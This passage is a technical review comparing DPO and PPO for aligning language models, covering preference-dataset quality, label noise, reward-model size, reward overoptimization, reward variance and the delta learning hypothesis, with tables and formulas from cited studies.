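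The overall averages give the claim very little support. StackExchange is the only dataset that improved on the SFT model under PPO but not under DPO, and under DPO it fell short by only 0.1 points. A laboratory that wanted the best average could have compared these five datasets using DPO, which takes less compute, and still picked the best one for PPO. A laboratory that cared mainly about coding would have been misled, because StackExchange lowered the coding score under DPO but raised it by 1.3 points under PPO.

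Some of the differences between categories may come from the training settings. The researchers tuned both algorithms in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback only, so the settings may suit the other three datasets less well. DPO made three passes over the data with $\beta=0.01$, while PPO made one pass over the prompts with $\beta=0.05$. With its smaller $\beta$, DPO may have moved further from the reference model. The Nectar results partly fit this explanation. Compared with the SFT model, DPO gained 11.5 points in truthfulness and lost 6.1 in coding, while PPO gained 3.5 in truthfulness and 0.5 in coding. With a larger $\beta$, DPO might have scored closer to PPO in both categories. The truthfulness score also comes from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, and is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

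Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out intermediate steps when given a mathematics problem, which is another possible reason for their better reasoning scores. They may have learned to do this because PPO rewards whole answers that the policy has just written, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### How far the comparison reaches

Ivison and colleagues also ranked fourteen datasets using DPO alone, from UltraFeedback at 61.0 down to the 2024 edition of Chatbot Arena at 51.5. They then chose four of the five datasets for the matched comparison because of their DPO results, taking the best from each type of source and the second best overall. A dataset that was poor under DPO but good under PPO therefore had little chance of being noticed. The five datasets came in the same order under both algorithms, but this is weaker evidence about the other nine, which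 were never tested with PPO. Later rankings can have the same limitation. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, compares five widely used preference collections and treats them as DPO datasets throughout.

Cutting the datasets to equal size lowered DPO's truthfulness score on StackExchange from 67.4 with all 500,000 pairs to 56.2 with 60,908, slightly below the SFT model. The gap between DPO and PPO on the full dataset could therefore be quite different from the one in the table.

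The paper contradicts itself on whether the result holds for another base model. Its text says that DPO did better than PPO with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in line with the other experiments. But PPO did better in those experiments, and the paper's own table also has PPO ahead on Llama 3, by 64.9 to 64.1 with a reward model of the same size as the policy. The sentence in the text is almost certainly a slip. The category scores changed more than the average did. On UltraFeedback, PPO beat DPO in truthfulness by 2.2 points with Llama 2 but lost by 1.8 with Llama 3. The interactions within categories may therefore be specific to one base model, even if they are too large to be noise.

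### Moving the starting model closer to the data

Xu and colleagues kept the preference data fixed and changed the starting policy. They used SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. They marked the more helpful response in each pair as better if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The first starting policy was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For the second, they continued SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, which made the policy's outputs more like the responses in the preference pairs.

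| Starting model | Algorithm | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| General SFT | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT continued on SafeRLHF | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT continued on SafeRLHF | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is sensitive to a mismatch between the policy and the preference data. The results support this, but they don't show that PPO is less sensitive. Additional SFT raised DPO's safety by 16.4 points and PPO's by only 0.1, but PPO was already at 99.5% and had almost no room to improve. On helpfulness, which has no such ceiling, the additional SFT raised DPO's score by 2.57 points and PPO's by 2.78, so the two algorithms gained about equally. The additional SFT also taught the model safe answers directly, which could have helped whether or not the mismatch mattered.

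The same experiments show that some preference pairs can make a model less safe but more helpful. When the researchers removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, DPO's safety rose from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness from −1.62 to 2.46. When they also removed the pairs in which both responses were safe, safety rose further, to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell to −2.86. The fall in helpfulness makes sense because the labels on those pairs recorded which answer was more helpful.

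Both studies used HH-RLHF, and their results seem to conflict. Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead by only 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers of two 7-billion-parameter models, and it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. These measures are very different, since a judge can prefer the way an answer is written even if the model is no better at arithmetic or coding. The studies also implemented PPO differently.

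PPO's results depend heavily on how it is implemented, so testing only a basic version can be misleading. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after SFT, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then normalized the advantages (estimates of how much better than expected each token turned out), made the training batches much larger, and gradually updated the reference model toward the policy. With all three changes, PPO reached 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised the average reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

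### Correct labels were not enough for code

In the programming experiments, a program counted as correct if it passed the test cases, so the labels were nearly perfect. CodeContests, a harder collection than APPS, comes with correct and incorrect programs, which Xu and colleagues used as chosen and rejected responses for DPO. In PPO, the model wrote new programs and was rewarded based on the test results. The researchers measured the share of problems the model solved when it wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten.

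| Training of Code Llama 34B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.2% |
| DPO on the stored programs | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass over the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, even though the chosen programs and the labels were correct. It may have failed because the programs were not generated by the model itself, but the researchers did not try DPO on stored programs from the model. Iterative DPO did use the model's own programs and still did worse than SFT.

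PPO training used a reliable check on every new program the model wrote, whereas DPO training used only the stored pairs, so this experiment does not compare the two algorithms on equal data. A matched test would have trained a reward model on those pairs and run PPO against its scores. The experiment does show that a program checker can be much more useful for scoring new attempts than for labelling old ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, uses checkers to score new attempts.

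### Better responses with the same judge

Public datasets differ in many ways, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to one property. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) built datasets that differed mainly in response quality. Their policy was a very small Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They generated all the responses with the SFT version of this model, so the data were on-policy at the start of training. Instead of human judges, they used a larger, existing reward model both to label the pairs and to score the trained policies, so every label was correct by the standard used in evaluation.

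Over five runs, DPO did worse on a mixed-quality dataset than on a high-quality one, while PPO, with a 70-million-parameter reward model, did about equally well on both. For the high-quality dataset, the model generated sixteen responses to each prompt. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other fifteen became the rejected response. For the low-quality dataset, the model generated only two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. Half the prompts in the mixed dataset came from the high-quality dataset and half from the low-quality one.

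DPO's gradient would lead one to expect this kind of interaction, but the experiment has some weaknesses. Improving the chosen responses also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, whose average scores were 1.84 points apart in the high-quality dataset and about 1.43 in the mixed one. Either the better responses or the wider gap could have helped DPO. PPO's steadiness is also ambiguous, because its scores were only comparable to DPO's overall. PPO may have trained well despite the mediocre half of the mixed data, or it may have failed to benefit from the better data. Finally, the researchers chose the training settings to suit DPO.

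The filtering method in the paper's title also supports the idea that poor chosen responses are the problem. Before each pass over the data, the policy writes a new answer to every prompt. If a reward model trained on the same pairs scores this answer above the chosen response, the method drops the pair. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on the mixed data did as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and HH-RLHF prompts, three quarters of the responses came from the SFT model and one quarter from the original dataset. Filtering raised the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4o, from 54.3% to 62.8% for helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness. Filtering used no new labels, so the original pairs already contained information about which chosen responses were poor that plain DPO had not used.

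Morimura and colleagues also explain why a poor chosen response should matter more than a good response that ends up rejected. A small training step $\Delta\theta$ changes the probability of a response by approximately

$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the log-probability gradients of the two responses have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles, DPO's step changes both log-probabilities by about the same amount in opposite directions. If the chosen response is five times as probable as the rejected one, its probability then changes five times as much. The researchers checked the two assumptions on responses to a single prompt, "Let's talk about", and found they largely held. But that prompt is very open-ended, and two answers to the same specific question probably have more in common.

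*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion about DPO from theory and experiments on several tasks. It found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones matters relatively little. This confirms that DPO is sensitive to response quality, but the evidence that PPO is less sensitive still comes largely from the experiment with the 160-million-parameter model. The DPO result is also hard to reconcile with Ivison and colleagues' finding that the strength of the models that generated UltraFeedback's responses made little difference to DPO.

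### Wrong labels

Other researchers have left the responses alone and flipped a random share of the labels. Suppose a judge prefers the yeast answer with probability $p$, and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. The yeast answer then carries the "better" mark with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

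As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better answer still wins most of the time, but less often than before. If it wins with probability $p = 0.9$ before flipping and 30% of the labels are flipped, it then wins with probability $\tilde p = 0.66$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. With unlimited data and models that can represent any reward, this difference shrinks equally for DPO and for PPO's reward model, so neither has an advantage.

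Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, extend this similarity to limited data. If the models are linear, learning from noisy labels is the same statistical problem under DPO as under reward-based training: estimating the parameters of a logistic regression. PPO's expected tolerance of scattered mistakes would therefore have to come from something a linear model leaves out. For example, a linear model leaves out a large policy's ability to memorize individual pairs, including the wrong ones.

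The harm should grow slowly at first and then quickly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected DPO's loss for a known flip rate and proved that the remaining error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The proof assumes a simplified policy and good coverage by the SFT model. The first factor is 1.25 with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 30% and 10 with 45%. Making up for a factor of 2.5 would take about six times as many pairs. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a curve of roughly this shape in two tasks. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points cost less than 10 points of performance, but above 40% they could cost 20 to 30. Even at 45% noise, training still did more good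 than harm.

Early measurements of how much flipped labels hurt DPO varied widely. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), its accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses fell from 63.6% to 55.2% with 40% of labels flipped, losing more than half of its margin over guessing. Two more recent papers found plain DPO more fragile than modified versions. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and SimPO, a related method, lost accuracy fastest among the loss functions tested. In *CompassDPO* (2026), DPO also declined faster than noise-corrected loss functions on safety data with up to 30% of labels flipped.

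Generating new responses is of limited use if their labels are unreliable. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO improved from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds with clean labels, but scored only 53.2 with 30% label noise.

These studies mostly compare DPO with other versions of DPO. *VRPO* (2025) instead compares a new method with PPO and other reinforcement-learning algorithms when the reward signal is noisy. A fair test of whether PPO tolerates wrong labels better than DPO would flip the same labels in the same dataset, then train DPO on that dataset and PPO with a reward model fitted to it. Without such a test, the evidence for PPO's advantage is mostly theoretical.

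DPO's weakness may also come from its standard loss rather than its lack of a reward model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose labels look unreliable. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, its policies won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with plain DPO trained on the original labels. Oddly, the win rate didn't fall as the noise increased, and the reweighting probably helps for other reasons too. The original labels may also contain mistakes, as *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* concluded when its modified loss beat plain DPO without any flipped labels. A laboratory with unreliable labels may be able to protect itself by changing DPO's loss, which takes far fewer resources than switching to PPO.

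## Does a larger reward model make better use of the same data?

PPO keeps the reward model separate from the policy, so a developer can enlarge the reward model without enlarging the policy, which isn't possible with DPO. The finished policy takes no more compute to run, because the developer needs the reward model only during training.

A larger reward model may learn more from the same preference pairs. It could also help PPO, which performed worse in Shi and colleagues' analysis when its reward model was too limited to represent what the judges want. But a larger model can memorize more of the mistakes in those pairs, so the benefit could depend on how clean the data are.

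### Experiments with clean labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

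As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell, even though its proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimization: the policy increasingly writes answers that the proxy overrates. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly the score rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$. With $a=1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises the score there from 1.36 to 1.79. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore train for longer before its score starts to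 fall, and it reaches a higher peak.

In the experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. These results favour large reward models, but they can't show what a large reward model does with bad labels, because the gold model applied the same rule to every pair and never made a mistake by its own standard.

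DPO can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

A recent experiment varied the amount of data and the size of the reward model together. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 pairs. They found that the improvement in gold score grows roughly as

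$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy that the developer allows. The formula resembles a known result about random draws from a bell curve, whose maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. More pairs make it possible to compare more responses, but the best of them is only slightly better than before.

If $K$ is large enough not to matter and a developer goes from 60,908 pairs to 259,851, $\log M$ rises from 11.0 to 12.5, and its square root rises by only about 6%. So even clean data of the same kind should add little once a dataset is this large. The formula fitted well for all three proxy sizes and with noisy labels. However, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N sampling or reweighted the initial policy according to the reward, instead of training policies with PPO. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses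 from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

### Four reward models trained on public data

Ivison and colleagues ran a similar test with public datasets and PPO. At each of two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone (60,908 pairs) and another on a mixture of 259,851 pairs. The mixture contained all of UltraFeedback and a sample of the same size from each of StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar. It also included two small datasets, HelpSteer (helpfulness ratings) and PRM800K (solutions to mathematics problems). In every run, they trained the same policy, Tülu 2 13B, on UltraFeedback prompts.

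The researchers evaluated the reward models in three ways. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response and measures how often a reward model ranks the two correctly. In the best-of-N test, the SFT model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. The third measure was the average benchmark score of a policy trained with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
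|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 average covers only benchmarks that require long answers, so it isn't comparable with the PPO column.

Whether the added data helped depends on the evaluation. It raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by 18.8 points and the larger one's by 0.3. In the best-of-16 test, the smaller model gained 1.4 points and the larger one lost 0.5. After PPO, the policies were worse at both sizes, by 0.6 and 1.0 points. The 13B reward model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score of the four but produced the worst policy.

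The table also shows that the larger reward model learned more from UltraFeedback, but very little of the benefit reached the policy. Trained on that dataset, the 70B model beat the 13B model by 12.6 points on RewardBench and by 4.2 in the best-of-16 test, but the policy trained with it was only 0.6 points better. About 0.4 of those 0.6 points came from one benchmark of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When the reward models were trained on the mixture, the larger one did worse on RewardBench, and its policy was just 0.2 points better.

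The paper reports results for one identical setup twice, and they differ by 0.5 points. The PPO differences are also close to that size, so a 0.6-point gain from a larger reward model could be chance. The losses from the added data are slightly more convincing because they occurred at both sizes. The two sizes are also harder to compare because the researchers used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 with the 13B reward models and 0.0325 with the 70B ones. They used a higher coefficient with the smaller model because policies trained against it got much worse with a weak penalty, while policies trained against the larger model did not. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

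About three quarters of the mixture's pairs came from datasets that gave worse results than UltraFeedback in DPO training, so the experiment probably lowered the average quality of the pairs as well as increasing their number.

### Do larger reward models learn more of the noise?

The added data had large effects on the 70B model, but they nearly cancelled out, so its RewardBench score rose only from 73.6 to 73.9.

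| RewardBench category | Effect of the mixture at 13B | Effect of the mixture at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +22.9 | −2.0 |
| Difficult chat | +11.9 | −8.3 |
| Safety | +33.7 | +19.6 |
| Reasoning | +13.1 | −8.9 |

The reasoning category consists mostly of code. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the StackExchange pairs are noisy and that the 70B model, with its greater capacity, fitted more of this noise. Some of the best-of-16 results support this explanation. The mixture lowered the 70B model's scores on two coding benchmarks by 1.8 and 2.9 points but left the 13B model's unchanged. The 70B model's largest loss, though, was 4.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. The 13B model gained 3.2 points on the same benchmark, and it's hard to see why noisy programming answers would have these effects. Training a 70B model on the mixture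 without StackExchange would be a simple test of the hypothesis, but the paper doesn't include one.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. With four sampled responses per prompt, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger one. With sixteen responses per prompt, the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. On AlignBench, which tests open-ended answers in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference labels, but they didn't test it either.

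The explanation is plausible, because opinions about open-ended answers are less consistent than judgments of whether a sum is right. But mixing data doesn't always make larger reward models worse. In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the original benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) combined two well-tested preference collections, the Tülu and Skywork mixtures. For every base model they tried, training on the combination produced a higher-scoring reward model than training on either collection alone. The quality of the added pairs may matter more than the mixing itself.

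Their leaderboard suggests that training can also matter more than size. Their best 70B reward model scored 76.1 and their best 8B model scored 72.8, but another developer's 8B model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1.

A large reward model doesn't guarantee that a large policy will improve much. When Hou and colleagues kept a 32B reward model and increased the policy from 9B to 200B parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. The gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model, so the reward model being smaller than the policy was probably not the only cause.

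### Why accuracy on stored pairs need not predict the policy

A reward model may rank a benchmark's stored responses well but inaccurately score the new ones that a policy generates during PPO. It may also rank two answers correctly but give them nearly the same score.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed why this second problem matters. Suppose a policy gives the yeast answer and the flour answer half the time each. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but reinforcement learning adjusts each answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. That distance is 0.01 for the first reward model and 0.4 for the second, so the policy hardly changes with the first.

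The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the mean, taken over responses the policy actually writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x,y)\big]$$

Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the average of this variance over the prompts, raised to the power $-1/3$. In the example the variances are 0.0001 and 0.16, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. Rescaling all of that model's scores doesn't necessarily help. A reward model can have a wide range of scores overall and still give almost equal scores to the responses that this policy tends to write.

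This is why two reward models can give the same results with best-of-N but different results with PPO. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it would pick the yeast answer every time with either reward model. PPO also depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and took the true labels from another reward model. One reward model was trained on stored UltraFeedback pairs and one on pairs the policy had written.

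| Training pairs | Accuracy on stored pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Written by the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |

A benchmark of stored responses would score the first reward model much higher. But the researchers found that reward models that were accurate on stored responses but not on the policy's own trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Across all the reward models in the experiment, the policy's true improvement after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. These figures come from a handful of models, including one that ranked responses perfectly but whose scores the researchers had deliberately compressed. That choice partly explains the negative correlation, and accuracy still matters in longer training,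 when errors have more time to push the policy in the wrong direction.

The best reward model also differed between policies in tests with public reward models, so no single ranking can be right for every policy.

Malik and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with PPO. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality, close to that of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These came from a different line of models than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu. PPO also worked less well when the reward model had been trained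 on different prompts from those used in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the quality of the trained policies among top reward models.

In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, all the reward models and the policy came from the Tülu 2 family, so differences between model families can't explain the gap there. The gap may arise partly because PPO usually moves the policy further from the SFT model than best-of-N sampling does, into text where the reward model is less reliable. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence from the SFT model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is only 1.8 for 16 samples.

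The two tests ranked the reward models differently on GSM8K. The 70B reward model trained on the mixture was the best of the four at picking correct answers, scoring 67.5% in the best-of-16 test, but the policy trained against it reached only 51.5%, compared with 58.0% for the policy trained against the 70B UltraFeedback model. The results were reversed on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers. The mixture lowered the 70B model's best-of-16 score from 22.4 to 19.0 but raised the score after PPO from 26.7 to 31.6. The GSM8K difference is uncertain because the test may have been small. All the reported accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests only 200 problems, and each figure would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

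### What happens with new prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a larger reward model helps PPO make better use of unlabelled prompts. They trained policies on three sets of prompts: GSM8K training questions, mathematics questions collected from several other sources, and 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback. Training on the GSM8K questions with a 70B reward model raised GSM8K test accuracy to 62%, from 46% for the SFT model.

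Not all of that gain came from the prompts. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback reached 58% with a larger set of ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, so the closely matched questions may have added only about 4 points. The smaller reward models benefited less. With the 13B model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of mathematics questions gave worse results than the UltraFeedback prompts. The other collected mathematics questions also helped little with the 13B model trained on the mixture and the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback. In these cases the policy was trained on the right subject, but the reward model had probably not learned to score mathematics answers well.

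The researchers then tried to improve the policy's general performance. They added 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and drew a random sample of the usual size, 60,908. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. With the best one, the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 62.8 to 62.4. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. UltraFeedback was already varied, and the new sample contained fewer of the prompts the reward model had trained on.

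Adding more prompts has had disappointing results in other studies too. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for PPO and saw the reward rise throughout training, while most benchmark scores stopped improving early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting training prompts and found that performance dropped when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this drop to a scarcity of good training prompts.

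The largest loss came when Ivison and colleagues used the mixed prompts with a different policy, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its average fell by 6.9 points, from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and truthfulness from 72.8 to 62.4. The 70B reward model presumably came from Llama 2, like the others in the paper, so this run may have combined both of the mismatches that Malik and colleagues later found harmful: a reward model from a different lineage than the policy, and prompts unlike those the reward model had trained on. The difference in lineage can't have caused the loss by itself, because the same policy and reward model gave the best Llama 3 result when the prompts came from UltraFeedback. But this was a single run, and PPO training sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the data.

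## Must the chosen responses be good, or only better than the rejected ones?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that weak chosen responses don't necessarily make a strong model worse, even though DPO raises the probability of the chosen response whatever its quality. In their view, a model can improve by learning from the quality gap between two responses, which they call the delta, even if it could have written something better than either. Two other groups who used DPO got results that seem to contradict this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than the gap. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairing a response from a large model with one from a small model hardly helps at all.

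### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and removed every response written by models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, an older chatbot. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen responses alone or by DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

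| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B model's gain of 0.6 points under DPO is small enough to be chance, but the 8.4-point difference between SFT and DPO is too large to be. Both methods used the same chosen responses. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, SFT lowered the 8B model's score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1.

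Next the researchers replaced quality with something they could count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings when the prompt asked for them.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
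| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two made it write 81. In one example, the DPO-trained model put nearly every word in bold. DPO can make a model exaggerate a feature far beyond its level in the chosen responses, and the preference pairs don't show where it should stop.

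A third experiment used responses of ordinary quality. For 50,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's own responses were the chosen ones and those of a 3B model from the same family were the rejected ones, so the 8B model never trained on an answer better than it could already write. DPO raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. These effects are small but in the expected direction.

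### How two weak sources can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that this can work for a simple classifier. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed direction. A student $\theta_0$ and two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, use the same rule with other directions in place of $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$.

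The better teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$, and the worse one supplies the rejected label $y_r$. The student learns to make $y_c$ more probable and $y_r$ less probable. The student's update on a single input $x$ is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$, which is zero whenever the teachers agree. Let $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the better and worse teachers' directions, scaled to length one. The average update over all inputs is proportional to $u_c-u_r$.

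The part of this that lies along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad they both are. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. If the errors have random directions, $\omega$ is close to zero when $d$ is large. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers will do once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

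The proof guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. For the same three accuracies and very large $d$, the formulas imply that stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, below both teachers. The assumption of random errors may also fail for language models, since they often learn from similar text. A mistake that both teachers make cancels out, but training reinforces a mistake that only the student and the better teacher make.

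*What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a formula that makes the same point for DPO itself. For one prompt, let $\pi_c(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ appears as the chosen response, and $\pi_r(y)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one, with the two drawn independently. The dataset then prefers response $a$ to response $b$ in proportion to $\pi_c(a)\pi_r(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_c(b)\pi_r(a)$. DPO's loss is smallest when the difference between the implicit rewards of $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two products. That gives

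$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor answer, $\beta$ is 1, and both generators are weaker than the policy.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
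| Policy after DPO | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

SFT trained to convergence would copy the chosen responses, lowering the share of good answers from 0.40 to 0.20. DPO raises the share from 0.40 to 0.55 because good answers appear twice as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones.

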